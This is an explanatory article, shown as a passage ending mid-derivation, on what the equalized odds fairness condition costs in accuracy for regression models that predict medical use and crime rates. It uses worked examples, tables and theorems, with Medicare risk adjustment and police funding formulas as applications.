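# What equalized odds costs in predictive accuracy when regression models predict medical use and crime rates

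## What does equalized odds ask of a regression model?

Public agencies often decide where to send money, care or police by predicting a number, such as how much medical care a person will use next year or a district's crime rate. Equalized odds is a fairness condition requiring that, among people or places with the same true outcome, these predictions have the same distribution in every group, with groups defined by race, sex or another sensitive characteristic. Models that meet this condition usually predict less accurately than models not required to meet it.

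Medicare Advantage, the part of US public health insurance run by private plans, is a large example of allocating money by prediction. The American Action Forum's *Risk Adjustment and Coding in Medicare Advantage* explains that the federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), uses a member's demographics and diagnoses from one period to estimate the relative cost of their care in a later year. Plans receive more for members with higher predicted costs. CMS is keeping the 2024 version of the model for 2027, according to its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (2026).

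In England and Wales, the government uses a similar formula for policing, which predicts demand to divide grants among 43 forces. The Home Office's *Guide to the police allocation formula* lists bars per hectare and the number of overcrowded households among its indicators. The government still divides the money for 2026–27 in the same shares as in 2013–14, according to the Home Office's *Police grant report (England and Wales) 2026 to 2027*. The Home Office deliberately left recorded crime out of the formula because forces record crime differently and funding by recorded crime could create perverse incentives, according to the office of Surrey's Police and Crime Commissioner (Surrey PCC, 2015).

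Research on equalized odds uses simpler versions of the same two tasks. *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) predicts medical use from a US household survey and violent crime from census and police data on US communities. Race is the sensitive characteristic in both tasks.

### Outcomes, predictions and error

A regression model predicts a numerical outcome, Y, whereas a classifier predicts a category. The regression model uses features, X, such as age, diagnoses or local unemployment, to produce a prediction, Ŷ. The sensitive attribute, A, is the group characteristic that should not unfairly influence Ŷ. A may be one of the features, but leaving it out does little to prevent this influence, because other features often carry the same information.

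Suppose a model predicts that four people will make 3, 5, 7 and 7 visits to a doctor in a year, and they actually make 2, 4, 6 and 12. The predictions miss by 1, 1, 1 and 5 visits. The squares of these misses add up to 28, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 28/4 = 7. Its square root, the root-mean-squared error (RMSE), is about 2.65 visits. RMSE is higher than the average miss of 2 visits because squaring gives the large miss extra weight. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for. Predicting the average of 6 visits for everyone would give an MSE of 14, so R² = 1 − 7/14 = 0.5.

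The cost in accuracy is usually measured against an unconstrained baseline, which is the same type of model trained only to minimise prediction error. Under squared error, no such model can do better than predicting the conditional mean, the average outcome among people who share the same features. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) sets this out, and also writes the overall mean squared error (MSE) as a sum of the groups' own MSEs, each weighted by the group's share of the population. If one group makes up 90% of the population and another 10%, then cutting the larger group's MSE by 1 lowers the total as much as cutting the smaller group's by 9. Apart from these weights, minimising the total takes no account of how the error is divided between groups.

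### From yes-or-no outcomes to numbers

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the term "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), but the idea is older. Hutchinson and Mitchell, in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), found the same requirement in a 1976 article on educational testing by Petersen and Novick.

For a yes-or-no outcome, equalized odds requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. If the model predicts who will need hospital care next year, its true positive rate is the share of people it flags among those who will need care, and its false positive rate is the share it flags among those who will not. A model that flags 80% of future patients in one group and 60% in another violates equalized odds, even if it flags equal numbers of people in both groups.

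Hardt and colleagues stated the general definition so that it covers outcomes of any kind: Ŷ and A must be independent given Y. In symbols, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. For a numerical prediction this means that

P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y)

for every cut-off t, every outcome y and every group a. Put another way, someone who already knows a person's true outcome learns nothing more about that person's group from seeing the prediction. Many authors call this condition separation; *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), for instance, uses that name and treats equalized odds as its form for yes-or-no outcomes. The independence statement is the same.

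The condition is easier to picture on a scatter plot with the true outcome on the horizontal axis and the prediction on the vertical one. A thin vertical slice at six visits contains only people who made six visits. Under the definition Romano and colleagues use, the predictions within each slice must have the same distribution in each group. A model fails if its predictions for the six-visit people average 5 in one group and 7 in the other. It also fails if both averages are 6 but the predictions run from 5 to 7 in one group and from 1 to 11 in the other, because the whole distribution must match, not only its centre.

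Equalized odds is harder to apply to continuous outcomes than to yes-or-no outcomes. Xi and Yu (2025) point out in *FairReweighing* that an exact value of a continuous outcome may never occur twice in the training data, so a group of people with equal outcomes may contain only one person. The probabilities also become density functions, as *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) notes, and analysts have to estimate them. The sensitive attribute can be continuous too. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) give the example of an ethnic group's share of a district's population, and the crime data describe communities in a similar way.

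### Four conditions that resemble it

Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A without conditioning on Y, so the distribution of predictions must be the same in each group. Calibration by group conditions on the prediction instead of the outcome. For example, within each group, the people for whom the model predicts 5 visits should average 5 visits.

Two further conditions concern only the size of the errors. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, study accuracy parity, which requires the same MSE (and so the same RMSE) in every group. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, design algorithms for bounded group loss, a condition from earlier work that caps each group's error and lets the errors differ below the cap. They prefer a cap because requiring equal errors can force a model to perform worse on every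 group to match the group that is hardest to predict.

An invented population of twelve people shows how predictions can meet some of these conditions but not others. In group 0, four people make 2 visits and two make 8. In group 1, two make 2 visits and four make 8. At each level of use, half the people in each group have medical records that clearly indicate their use, and the other half have ambiguous records. The table lists six ways to predict their visits, with a dot separating the predictions for light users from those for heavy users. The cap in the last column is an RMSE of 2.5 visits.

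| Rule | Predictions, group 0 | Predictions, group 1 | RMSE, groups 0 / 1 | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Calibration by group | Equal RMSE | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 2 2 2 · 8 8 | 2 2 · 8 8 8 8 | 0 / 0 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 for everyone | 5 5 5 5 · 5 5 | 5 5 · 5 5 5 5 | 3.00 / 3.00 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 for ambiguous records | 2 2 5 5 · 5 8 | 2 5 · 5 5 8 8 | 2.12 / 2.12 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
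| Group average for ambiguous records | 2 2 4 4 · 4 8 | 2 6 · 6 6 8 8 | 2.00 / 2.00 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal quotas of 2s and 8s | 2 2 2 8 · 8 8 | 2 2 · 2 8 8 8 | 2.45 / 2.45 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Misses half the heavy users | 2 2 2 2 · 2 8 | 2 2 · 2 2 8 8 | 2.45 / 3.46 | yes | no | no | no | no |

The second row shows that a model can satisfy equalized odds without being useful. Any constant prediction satisfies the condition, as Hardt and colleagues remark, but it is useless for deciding who needs what. Equalized odds therefore only makes sense alongside a measure of accuracy.

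In the last row, group 1 has the larger RMSE because it has more heavy users, even though the two groups fare identically in each slice. In both groups, the model gets all the light users right and misses half the heavy ones. Hardt and colleagues wrote that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in all groups, which is true within each slice but need not be true of a group's overall error. Chi and colleagues showed more generally that the gap between two groups' MSEs cannot exceed the sum of two quantities. The first grows with the difference between the groups' outcome distributions, and the second grows with the difference between their average predictions at the same outcome. Equalized odds brings the second quantity to zero, but no model can change the first because it depends only on the population.

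### The perfect-predictor argument

The first row illustrates the argument that Hardt and colleagues used against demographic parity. If Ŷ = Y for everyone, all the people in a slice receive the same prediction, their true outcome. Predictions then can't vary with group inside a slice, so equalized odds holds for any population. But a perfect model can violate demographic parity, because its predictions have the same distribution as the outcomes and so differ between groups whenever the outcomes do. In the table, a perfect model predicts 8 visits for a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1, so an agency that insisted on demographic parity would have to reject it.

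Demographic parity also allows careless predictions, because errors in opposite directions can make the two groups' totals match. In the row with equal quotas, both groups receive three predictions of 2 and three of 8. To fill these quotas, the model predicts heavy use for a light user in group 0 and light use for a heavy user in group 1. Xi and Yu prefer separation partly because such errors do not help a model satisfy it.

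The argument rules out demographic parity for anyone who thinks a flawless forecast cannot be unfair. It gives no reason to choose equalized odds over calibration by group or equal RMSE, because a perfect predictor meets those criteria too. But nobody can perfectly predict next year's doctor visits, and the choice between the criteria matters when models make mistakes, because equalized odds and calibration then diverge.

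### The conflict with calibration

In the table, only the perfect rule meets both conditions. This reflects a general theorem that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* about scores that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They combined calibration within groups with two balance conditions, which require people who turn out positive to have the same average score in each group, and likewise people who turn out negative. The balance conditions are weaker than equalized odds because they concern only averages. Even so, a score can satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of positives. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to satisfying all three only if the data come close to one of those situations.

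For numerical outcomes, a version from 1971 gives a feel for the size of the disagreement. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe how the psychologist Richard Darlington rewrote several fairness criteria for test scores as correlations. Write r(A,Y) for the correlation between group and outcome, and r(Ŷ,Y) for the correlation between prediction and outcome. The counterpart of equalized odds is then

r(A,Ŷ) = r(A,Y) × r(Ŷ,Y),

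and the counterpart of calibration is

r(A,Ŷ) = r(A,Y) / r(Ŷ,Y).

Suppose group and outcome correlate at 0.2, the value in Darlington's graph, and the model is moderately accurate, with r(Ŷ,Y) = 0.5. Equalized odds then requires the predictions to correlate with group at 0.1, while calibration requires 0.4. The gap between these values widens as the model gets worse, and disappears only when prediction is perfect or when group and outcome are uncorrelated. Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that the formulas match the criteria only if all three variables are jointly normal. A racial category is not normally distributed, so these figures are best treated as an illustration.

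*Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives a more general proof. It replaces calibration with sufficiency, a closely related condition that requires the outcome to be independent of group given the prediction. If equalized odds (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y) and sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | Ŷ) both hold, then A is independent of the pair (Ŷ, Y), and hence of Y alone. So when outcomes differ by group, at least one of the two conditions must fail.

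The proof assumes that every combination of group, prediction and outcome is possible. Without that assumption, there are contrived exceptions. Suppose people make 0, 2, 10 or 12 visits, and a model predicts 1 for those who make 0 or 2 and 11 for those who make 10 or 12. If 0 and 2 are equally common within each group, and so are 10 and 12, the model satisfies both sufficiency and separation despite its errors, however many heavy users each group has. Predictions of medical use or crime rates rarely sort people so cleanly. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) takes the conflict as given and looks for classifiers that satisfy sufficiency and deviate as little as possible from separation.

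When an agency pays according to predicted visits, the conflict affects how much money each group receives. One rule for ambiguous records predicts 5 visits for all of them, though the people with these records average 4 visits in group 0 and 6 in group 1. The agency would then fund 27 visits for group 0, which makes 24, and 33 for group 1, which makes 36. The model satisfies equalized odds but shifts money away from the group that uses more care. The other rule predicts each group's own average, which makes the totals exactly right. But light users then get an average prediction of 3 visits in group 0 and 4 in group 1, and heavy users get 6 in group 0 and 7 in group 1, so the agency pays different amounts for people who use the same amount of care.

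The first complaint would come from an official who sees only the prediction and wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues note that without calibration, such an official has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. The second complaint would come from the people whose outcomes are being predicted. Official practice gives more weight to the first. CMS's *Risk Adjustment in Medicare Advantage* (2024), a report to Congress, evaluates the Medicare model with predictive ratios, which divide predicted by actual cost, for subgroups such as tenths of predicted risk or people with a given number of chronic conditions. In the invented example, the rule that meets equalized odds would have ratios of 1.13 and 0.92 for the two groups, while calibration would give 1 for both.

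### Equal need, equal treatment

Equalized odds is desirable in allocation because, if the outcome measures need, people with equal need should fare equally. Romano and colleagues make this case for both of their tasks: two people with the same medical use, or two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate, would receive the same treatment regardless of race or racial makeup. They call equalized odds a useful safeguard against later misuse of the predictions, and add that deploying such a model ethically takes further care.

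Equalized odds guarantees "the same treatment" only in the sense that people with equal need have the same chance of each prediction, whatever their group. Two people with equal need can still get different predictions. In the third row of the table, one light user gets a prediction of 2 and another gets 5. Equalized odds also does not correct the prediction for a person whose need the model underestimates.

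Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a harder objection in *Classification*: enforcing equal error rates can leave some group with worse predictions than it could have had, because an optimal predictor generally has different error rates when outcomes differ between groups. They reply that requiring equal error rates draws attention to whom mistakes harm, which matters most when the larger errors fall on groups that are already disadvantaged. Measuring errors by group also gives the agency a reason to collect better data. These arguments support measuring violations of equalized odds more strongly than they support requiring every model to eliminate them.

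Everything above assumes that the recorded outcome, Y, is accurate. Comparing groups at equal Y compares them at equal need only if Y measures need equally well in every group. Tang and Zhang state that conditioning on the recorded outcome, or even computing a model's error against it, is justified only when that outcome is unbiased. Xi and Yu assume that the records are accurate and fair, and leave it to experts in the relevant field to judge whether they are. Counts of doctor visits omit care that people needed but did not get, and police figures omit crimes that nobody reported.

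## Why does equalized odds usually raise prediction error?

Equalized odds usually raises prediction error because it narrows the choice of models. Without it, an analyst can choose the predictor with the lowest mean squared error (MSE) among all those of a given type, such as linear equations in the features. Requiring equalized odds rules out the predictors that violate it. The best remaining predictor can't have a lower MSE on the same population than the best in the full set, and the two are equal only if a predictor with the lowest MSE already satisfies equalized odds.

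In the invented population of twelve people, the most accurate rule predicts that people with ambiguous records will have their group's average number of visits, either 4 or 6. This rule has an MSE of 4 but violates equalized odds. Predicting 5 visits for everyone with an ambiguous record satisfies equalized odds but raises the MSE to 4.5, which increases the RMSE by 6%.

The argument applies to the best possible models. Models trained on limited data fall short of these, so a fairness constraint can occasionally lower the error on new data, by luck or by preventing overfitting. When many models are almost equally accurate, one of them may also come close to equalized odds. Still, error usually rises, as the argument implies. In Romano and colleagues' experiments on medical use and crime, every model trained towards equalized odds had a slightly higher RMSE than its unconstrained baseline.

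### The cost as a distance

Let m(X) = E[Y | X] be the average outcome among people who share the features X, which may include A. For any predictor f, the miss splits into two parts:

Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)].

Squaring this produces the square of each part and a cross term, twice their product. Among people with the same features, the second part is a fixed number and the first averages zero, so the cross term averages zero too. This leaves

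MSE(f) = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²].

The first term is the variation in outcomes among people with identical features, which no model using those features can predict. The second is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the best ones. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) calls this reducible part of the error "excess risk". An unconstrained model can bring it to zero by predicting m(X). If m violates equalized odds, a constrained model can't do that, and the constraint raises the lowest achievable error by the average squared distance from m to the nearest predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

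In the population of twelve, the fair rule differs from the best rule by one visit for the six people with ambiguous records and agrees with it for the other six. The average squared difference between the two rules' predictions is therefore 0.5, which equals the rise in MSE from 4 to 4.5.

The same approach works for other fairness conditions. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) measures the excess risk of a class of fair regression models relative to the same baseline, the conditional mean given the features and the group. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, leave out the unpredictable term and define a model's risk as its squared distance from the best predictor. Both papers focus on demographic parity, which has a more developed mathematical theory than equalized odds.

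The distance also shows why the two conditions raise prediction error by different amounts. If the features determine the outcome, the best predictor is perfect and already satisfies equalized odds, so requiring equalized odds adds no error. Demographic parity can still raise error substantially in that case, as *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* shows.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose an agency predicts medical use per resident, Y, for a large number of districts. A is the share of residents who belong to a certain group. Both are normally distributed and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The agency also has a rough survey estimate of use, X1 = Y + noise, where the noise is normal, has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. A linear model predicts

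Ŷ = wA + vX1.

The most accurate weights leave errors uncorrelated with both inputs. This requires w + v/2 = 1/2 and w/2 + 2v = 1, so w = 2/7 and v = 3/7. The MSE is 3/7, or 0.429, and the RMSE is 0.655.

To apply equalized odds, the agency needs the covariance between Ŷ and A that remains once Y is known. This partial covariance is

Cov(Ŷ, A) − Cov(Ŷ, Y) × Cov(A, Y) / Var(Y) = (w + v/2) − (w/2 + v)/2 = 3w/4.

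For jointly normal variables, a partial covariance of zero given Y means independence given Y, so Ŷ satisfies equalized odds only if w = 0. The survey estimate can keep any weight because its noise is independent of A. Its best weight is 1/2, which gives an MSE of 0.5 and an RMSE of 0.707, 8% above the baseline.

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) named the zero-covariance condition "equalized correlations". It is the same as Darlington's 1971 counterpart of equalized odds if Ŷ, A and Y have non-zero variances. They describe it as generally weaker than equalized odds, but prove that the two are equivalent for linear predictors when the features, A and Y are jointly normal. They also show how to correct the most accurate linear predictor without using the features again. In the example, the correction subtracts one third of (A − Ŷ/2) from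 each prediction, which cancels the weight on A and raises the weight on X1 from 3/7 to 1/2.

A more elaborate model would not help the agency. Woodworth and colleagues prove that in the jointly normal case, the best predictor satisfying equalized odds is linear. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* gives a more general argument that leads to the same conclusion here. Suppose a predictor uses A and satisfies equalized odds, and we replace A with the same fixed value for every district. At a given Y, X1 has the same distribution whatever A is, so the new predictor has the same distribution as the original at each Y, and therefore the same MSE. The new predictor uses only X1, and the best prediction from X1 alone is X1/2, so the original cannot beat X1/2 either. The same reasoning shows that no fair rule in the population of twelve can beat the one that predicts 5.

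Demographic parity raises prediction error more than equalized odds does in this example. It requires Cov(Ŷ, A) = w + v/2 = 0, so A must get a negative weight to cancel the information about A in X1.

| Predictor | Weight on A | Weight on X1 | MSE | RMSE | Rise in RMSE | Average of Y − Ŷ when A = a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.655 | – | 0 |
| Equalized odds | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 8% | 0.25a |
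| Demographic parity | −0.214 | 0.429 | 0.679 | 0.824 | 26% | 0.5a |

The last column shows that the fair predictors err systematically by group. In districts with A = a, the outcome and the survey estimate both average 0.5a. Under equalized odds the model halves the survey estimate, so its average prediction is 0.25a, which is off by 0.25a. The model therefore underestimates medical use by a quarter of a standard deviation on average in districts where A is one standard deviation above the mean, and overestimates it by the same amount where A is one standard deviation below.

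When nothing else is known about a district, it is right to halve a noisy survey result, because this pulls the estimate towards the overall average. The unconstrained model pulls the estimate towards the average for districts with the same A, which is more accurate but violates equalized odds. Using the overall average instead adds a systematic error whose average square is 0.25² = 0.0625, which is most of the total rise in MSE of 0.0714.

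### Why a moderate constraint is cheap

The agency could also reduce the weight on A without removing it. If it readjusts the weight on X1 each time, the MSE is

3/7 + (7/8) × (2/7 − w)².

Prediction error rises with the square of the reduction in w, whereas the violation, 3w/4, falls in direct proportion to it. The first reductions from the baseline therefore add almost no error.

| Share of A's weight removed | MSE | RMSE | Rise in RMSE |
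|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.429 | 0.655 | – |
| 25% | 0.433 | 0.658 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.446 | 0.668 | 2.1% |
| 75% | 0.469 | 0.685 | 4.6% |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.707 | 8.0% |

Halving the weight on A removes half the violation of equalized odds and adds about a quarter as much prediction error as removing the weight entirely. Removing the last quarter of the weight adds nearly seven times as much error as removing the first quarter.

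This pattern doesn't depend on the example's particular numbers. At the minimum of a smooth error curve the slope is zero, so a small step away raises the error only in proportion to the square of the step. The violation generally has no minimum at that point, so it falls in proportion to the step itself. Chzhen and Schreuder worked out the whole trade-off curve for demographic parity and found that the best partly fair predictions are weighted averages of the most accurate prediction and the fully fair one. Halving their measure of unfairness adds only about 8.5% of the rise in MSE that full parity would bring. But their measure squares the gap between groups, so halving it shrinks the gap by only 29%. Halving the gap adds a quarter of the full rise in MSE, as in the example. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) finds the same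 kind of averaging in linear models, where each group's average prediction moves part of the way to the population's.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* proves that each further reduction of the same size in the equalized odds violation lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. This result holds when accuracy and the violation are both measured in units of information and predictions can come from a random choice between two predictors.

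A small reported rise in error is therefore of little use without a measure of how much of the equalized odds violation the model removed. In the example, an analyst could report a 0.5% rise in RMSE for a model that keeps three quarters of the original violation.

The choice of error measure also affects how large the increase in error looks. RMSE is the square root of MSE, so a small percentage rise in MSE is about half as large in RMSE. Full equalized odds raises MSE by 16.7% and RMSE by 8.0%. This approximation is less accurate for large changes, such as under demographic parity, which raises MSE by 58% and RMSE by 26%.

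### The price of fairness on six datasets

An accuracy–fairness curve plots the lowest achievable error against the permitted fairness violation. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) traced such curves on six datasets in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*. They trained linear and logistic models to minimise prediction error plus λ times a fairness penalty, repeating this for many values of λ.

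Their penalties compare pairs of people or places, one from each group, and give more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. The individual penalty squares the difference between the two predictions in each pair and averages the results, so every difference adds to the penalty. The group penalty averages the differences before squaring, so an overestimate in one pair can offset an underestimate in another. A third, hybrid penalty, for yes-or-no outcomes, allows offsetting only between pairs with the same outcome.

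Like equalized odds, the individual and group penalties concern differences between groups at similar outcomes, but neither tests for equalized odds. The group penalty can be zero even when the two groups' distributions of predictions differ. The individual penalty increases with any spread in predictions between people with the same outcome, even if both groups have the same spread. As λ grew, all the models approached a constant prediction, even on datasets where a more useful model might have satisfied equalized odds.

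To compare datasets, Berk and colleagues defined the price of fairness. Let α be the share of the baseline's penalty that a model may keep. Then

PoF(α) = lowest MSE with a penalty of at most α times the baseline's / baseline MSE.

The price is 1 when α = 1 and never decreases as α falls. If the agency in the example used the partial covariance as its penalty, the price would be 1.04 at α = 0.5 and 1.17 at α = 0. Because α is relative to each baseline, a model with a high price on one dataset may have a smaller absolute violation than a model with a low price on another.

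The table describes the curves for the individual penalty.

| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Records | Groups by | How error rose as the penalty fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 a year | 32,561 | Gender | At a roughly constant rate |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate in US communities | 1,994 | Race | At a roughly constant rate |
| COMPAS | Violent reoffending within two years | 3,373 | Race | Hardly at all, then steeply |
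| Default | Failure to repay credit card debt in Taiwan | 30,000 | Gender | Hardly at all, then steeply |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 27,478 | Gender | At a roughly constant rate |
| Sentencing | Length of prison sentence | 5,969 | Gender | At a roughly constant rate |

COMPAS and Default fit the flat-curve argument well. The other four datasets show its limits, because it doesn't establish how far the flat stretch extends. If that stretch is short, accuracy appears to fall steadily as fairness increases, almost from the start.

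The increase in prediction error from the fairness penalties also varied by dataset. It stayed small on COMPAS and Sentencing but grew steadily on Communities and Crime and on Law School. On Default, it became large under the group and hybrid penalties but not under the individual penalty. Berk and colleagues concluded that the trade-off depends heavily on the domain and follows few general rules.

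Those experiments used 2017 methods and simple models, some of which predicted poorly, as the authors acknowledged. Large differences between domains also appear in more recent work on yes-or-no predictions, though that work focuses more on whether a correction reduces disparities than on how much it reduces accuracy. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one method of adjusting decision thresholds in eight evaluations, including COMPAS and a US medical survey. The adjustment reduced disparities in 9 of the 14 cases where the groups' rates of positive predictions initially differed by more than 0.2, and increased them in 3 of the 4 cases where the initial difference was below 0.05. It also reduced disparities in the other five large-disparity cases when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data. Some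 of the variation between domains may therefore come from small samples and from how analysts fit the correction.

### What makes the cost large

Varying the correlation and the survey noise in the two-input example shows what drives the cost there. Let ρ be the correlation between A and Y, and s the variance of the noise in X1. The MSE under equalized odds, divided by the baseline MSE, is

1 + [ρ² / (1 − ρ²)] × [s / (1 + s)].

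The first bracket grows as outcomes differ more between groups, and the second grows as the other features get weaker.

| Correlation of A and Y | Noise variance in X1 | Baseline RMSE | Rise under equalized odds | Rise under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.700 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.655 | 8% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.514 | 37% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 3% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.795 | 13% | 18% |

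Equalized odds raises prediction error less when the data are better. With an accurate survey, the agency gains little from using A, so ignoring it adds little error. Demographic parity adds the same amount to the MSE whatever the survey's quality, so the percentage increase is larger when a better survey lowers the baseline. An agency that wants to satisfy equalized odds therefore has a good reason to invest in better features.

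The rise in error also depends on group sizes. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) derive an exact formula for demographic parity with two groups. The MSE rises by the product of the two groups' population shares and the average squared gap removed between their predictions, compared rank by rank. Suppose one group's predictions are 2 visits higher at every rank. Closing the gap adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 to the MSE if the groups are equally large, but only 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.36 if they make up 90% and 10% of the population. The total rise can be small even when a minority's predictions change a lot. In the second case, the smaller group's predictions move by 1.8 visits and the larger group's by 0.2.

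Equalized odds can still raise prediction error after A is removed from the inputs if the model has proxies, which are features that carry information about A. Suppose the agency replaces A with a proxy equal to A plus independent noise of variance 1. Equalized odds then requires the model to ignore the proxy, which raises RMSE by 3.5%. If the noise has a variance of 0.25, the proxy carries more information about A and RMSE rises by 6.1%, closer to the 8% rise for A itself.

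Equalized odds can raise error much more when the main feature is also the proxy and the model can't use the sensitive attribute, A. Suppose the survey overstates use in districts where A is high, so that it measures Y + 0.5A + noise. With A among its inputs, the model can subtract the 0.5A, and equalized odds still raises RMSE by 8%. Without A it can't, and the only linear predictor that satisfies equalized odds is a constant. RMSE then rises from 0.657 to 1, or 52%. Berk and colleagues found a smaller effect in practice. Giving each group its own model barely improved the trade-off on most of their datasets, partly because separate models overfitted more.

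The rise in error can depend heavily on the type of model, as a simulation by Romano and colleagues shows. In their data, the outcome depends on one feature in the majority group and on another in the minority. They fitted a single linear equation to both groups without using A, and training it towards equalized odds raised RMSE from 2.40 to 3.40, or 42%. Separate equations for the two groups could reach an RMSE of 1, the level of the noise, and would satisfy equalized odds exactly because the groups differ only in which feature matters. Even a single equation can satisfy equalized odds with an RMSE of about 3.02 if it gives the two features equal weight. The reported rise therefore reflects the use of a single equation and imperfect training as well as the constraint itself.

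Equalized odds can raise prediction error even when the groups have the same distribution of outcomes, if the data are noisier for one of them. Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of Y, but the noise in X1 has a variance of 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. The best model has an MSE of 0.5 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, and an overall RMSE of 0.806. Equalized odds requires the predictions to be equally spread out in both groups at each value of Y. The agency can't make the second group's data more informative, so the best it can do is add noise to the first group's data until both groups have an MSE of 0.8. This raises overall RMSE by 11% without making predictions more accurate for either group.

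*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which noise targeted at one group means that only decision rules that ignore the data entirely can satisfy equalized odds. If one group's data carry no information about its outcomes, its predictions cannot vary with those outcomes, and equalized odds then requires the same of every other group's predictions. Romano and colleagues warn that requiring exact equalized odds may force analysts to destroy information on purpose.

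## Can a regression model satisfy equalized odds exactly?

A regression model can always satisfy equalized odds exactly by predicting the same number for everyone, but doing so with useful predictions is much harder. The agency in the two-input example did it by giving A no weight, which worked only because the survey's noise was unrelated to A. Tang and Zhang studied less convenient data and concluded that a model generally can't satisfy equalized odds unless its predictions are partly random.

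### Linear models with non-normal noise

Tang and Zhang begin with a measured feature X and an unmeasured feature H, which both depend on A and together produce the outcome:

X = qA + E_X

H = bA + E_H

Y = cX + dH + E_Y

Here q, b, c and d are constants, and A and the three noise terms are independent of each other. If Y is a district's crime rate, A could be its racial composition, X its unemployment rate and H an unrecorded cause of crime. A linear model predicts Ŷ = αA + βX. Its inputs contain no information about E = dE_H + E_Y, the noise that reaches Y without passing through X.

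Their first theorem assumes that X affects the outcome (c ≠ 0), that Y depends on A (qc + bd ≠ 0), and that the noise terms E_X and E have smooth densities that are positive everywhere. If at most one of the noise terms is Gaussian, every linear predictor that uses X violates equalized odds. Ignoring X doesn't help, because that leaves only a constant or a multiple of A.

The proof looks at people with the same Y. Among them, Ŷ and A are independent only if the logarithm of their joint density splits into a part without A and a part without Ŷ. The densities of E_X and E both mix A with Ŷ, so their contributions must cancel:

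k × (log p_E)″ = m × (log p_{E_X})″

for every combination of A, Ŷ and Y, where k and m depend only on the coefficients and weights. Changing Y while holding A and Ŷ fixed changes E but not E_X, so the left side must be constant. Only a normal density has a logarithm with a constant second derivative, so E is normal. The right side is then constant too, which makes E_X normal. (The assumptions rule out k = 0.) If both terms are normal, exactly one ratio of weights works:

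α/β = (bcdσ_X² − qσ_E²) / (c²σ_X² + σ_E²),

where σ_X² and σ_E² are the variances of E_X and E.

An example with dice shows what goes wrong when the noise isn't normal. Suppose a person's yearly visits to the doctor are Y = A + X + E, where A is 0 in one group and 2 in another group of the same size, X is a recorded health score, and E is unrecorded. X and E are rolls of two fair dice, independent of each other and of A. The formula gives A half the weight of X, so the obvious candidate for a fair model is the score S = X + A/2.

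| Actual visits | Equally likely scores, A = 0 | Equally likely scores, A = 2 | Average in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 |

The group averages match at every number of visits that occurs in both groups, and the partial covariance between S and A is zero. S therefore meets Woodworth and colleagues' condition of equalized correlations. But it violates equalized odds, because the scores are more spread out in one group than in the other. If the noise were normal with equal variance, the spread would be the same in both groups and S would satisfy equalized odds.

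Tang and Zhang saw the same failure in simulations. When they fitted linear models with equalized correlations to data with non-normal noise, the predictions still clearly depended on A among cases with similar outcomes. Adding more checks like equal correlations can't fully fix this. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that, for yes-or-no outcomes, no finite list of checks can guarantee separation when a score can take infinitely many values.

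### Any deterministic model

The second theorem covers every deterministic model f(A, X), meaning one that always gives the same prediction for the same inputs. Take the people in group a with outcome y, and add up the probability of all the feature values for which the model predicts ŷ. In symbols, this total is

Q(a, y, ŷ) = ∫ δ(ŷ − f(a, x)) p(x | a, y) dx,

where the delta function δ picks out the values of x with f(a, x) = ŷ. The model satisfies equalized odds if and only if

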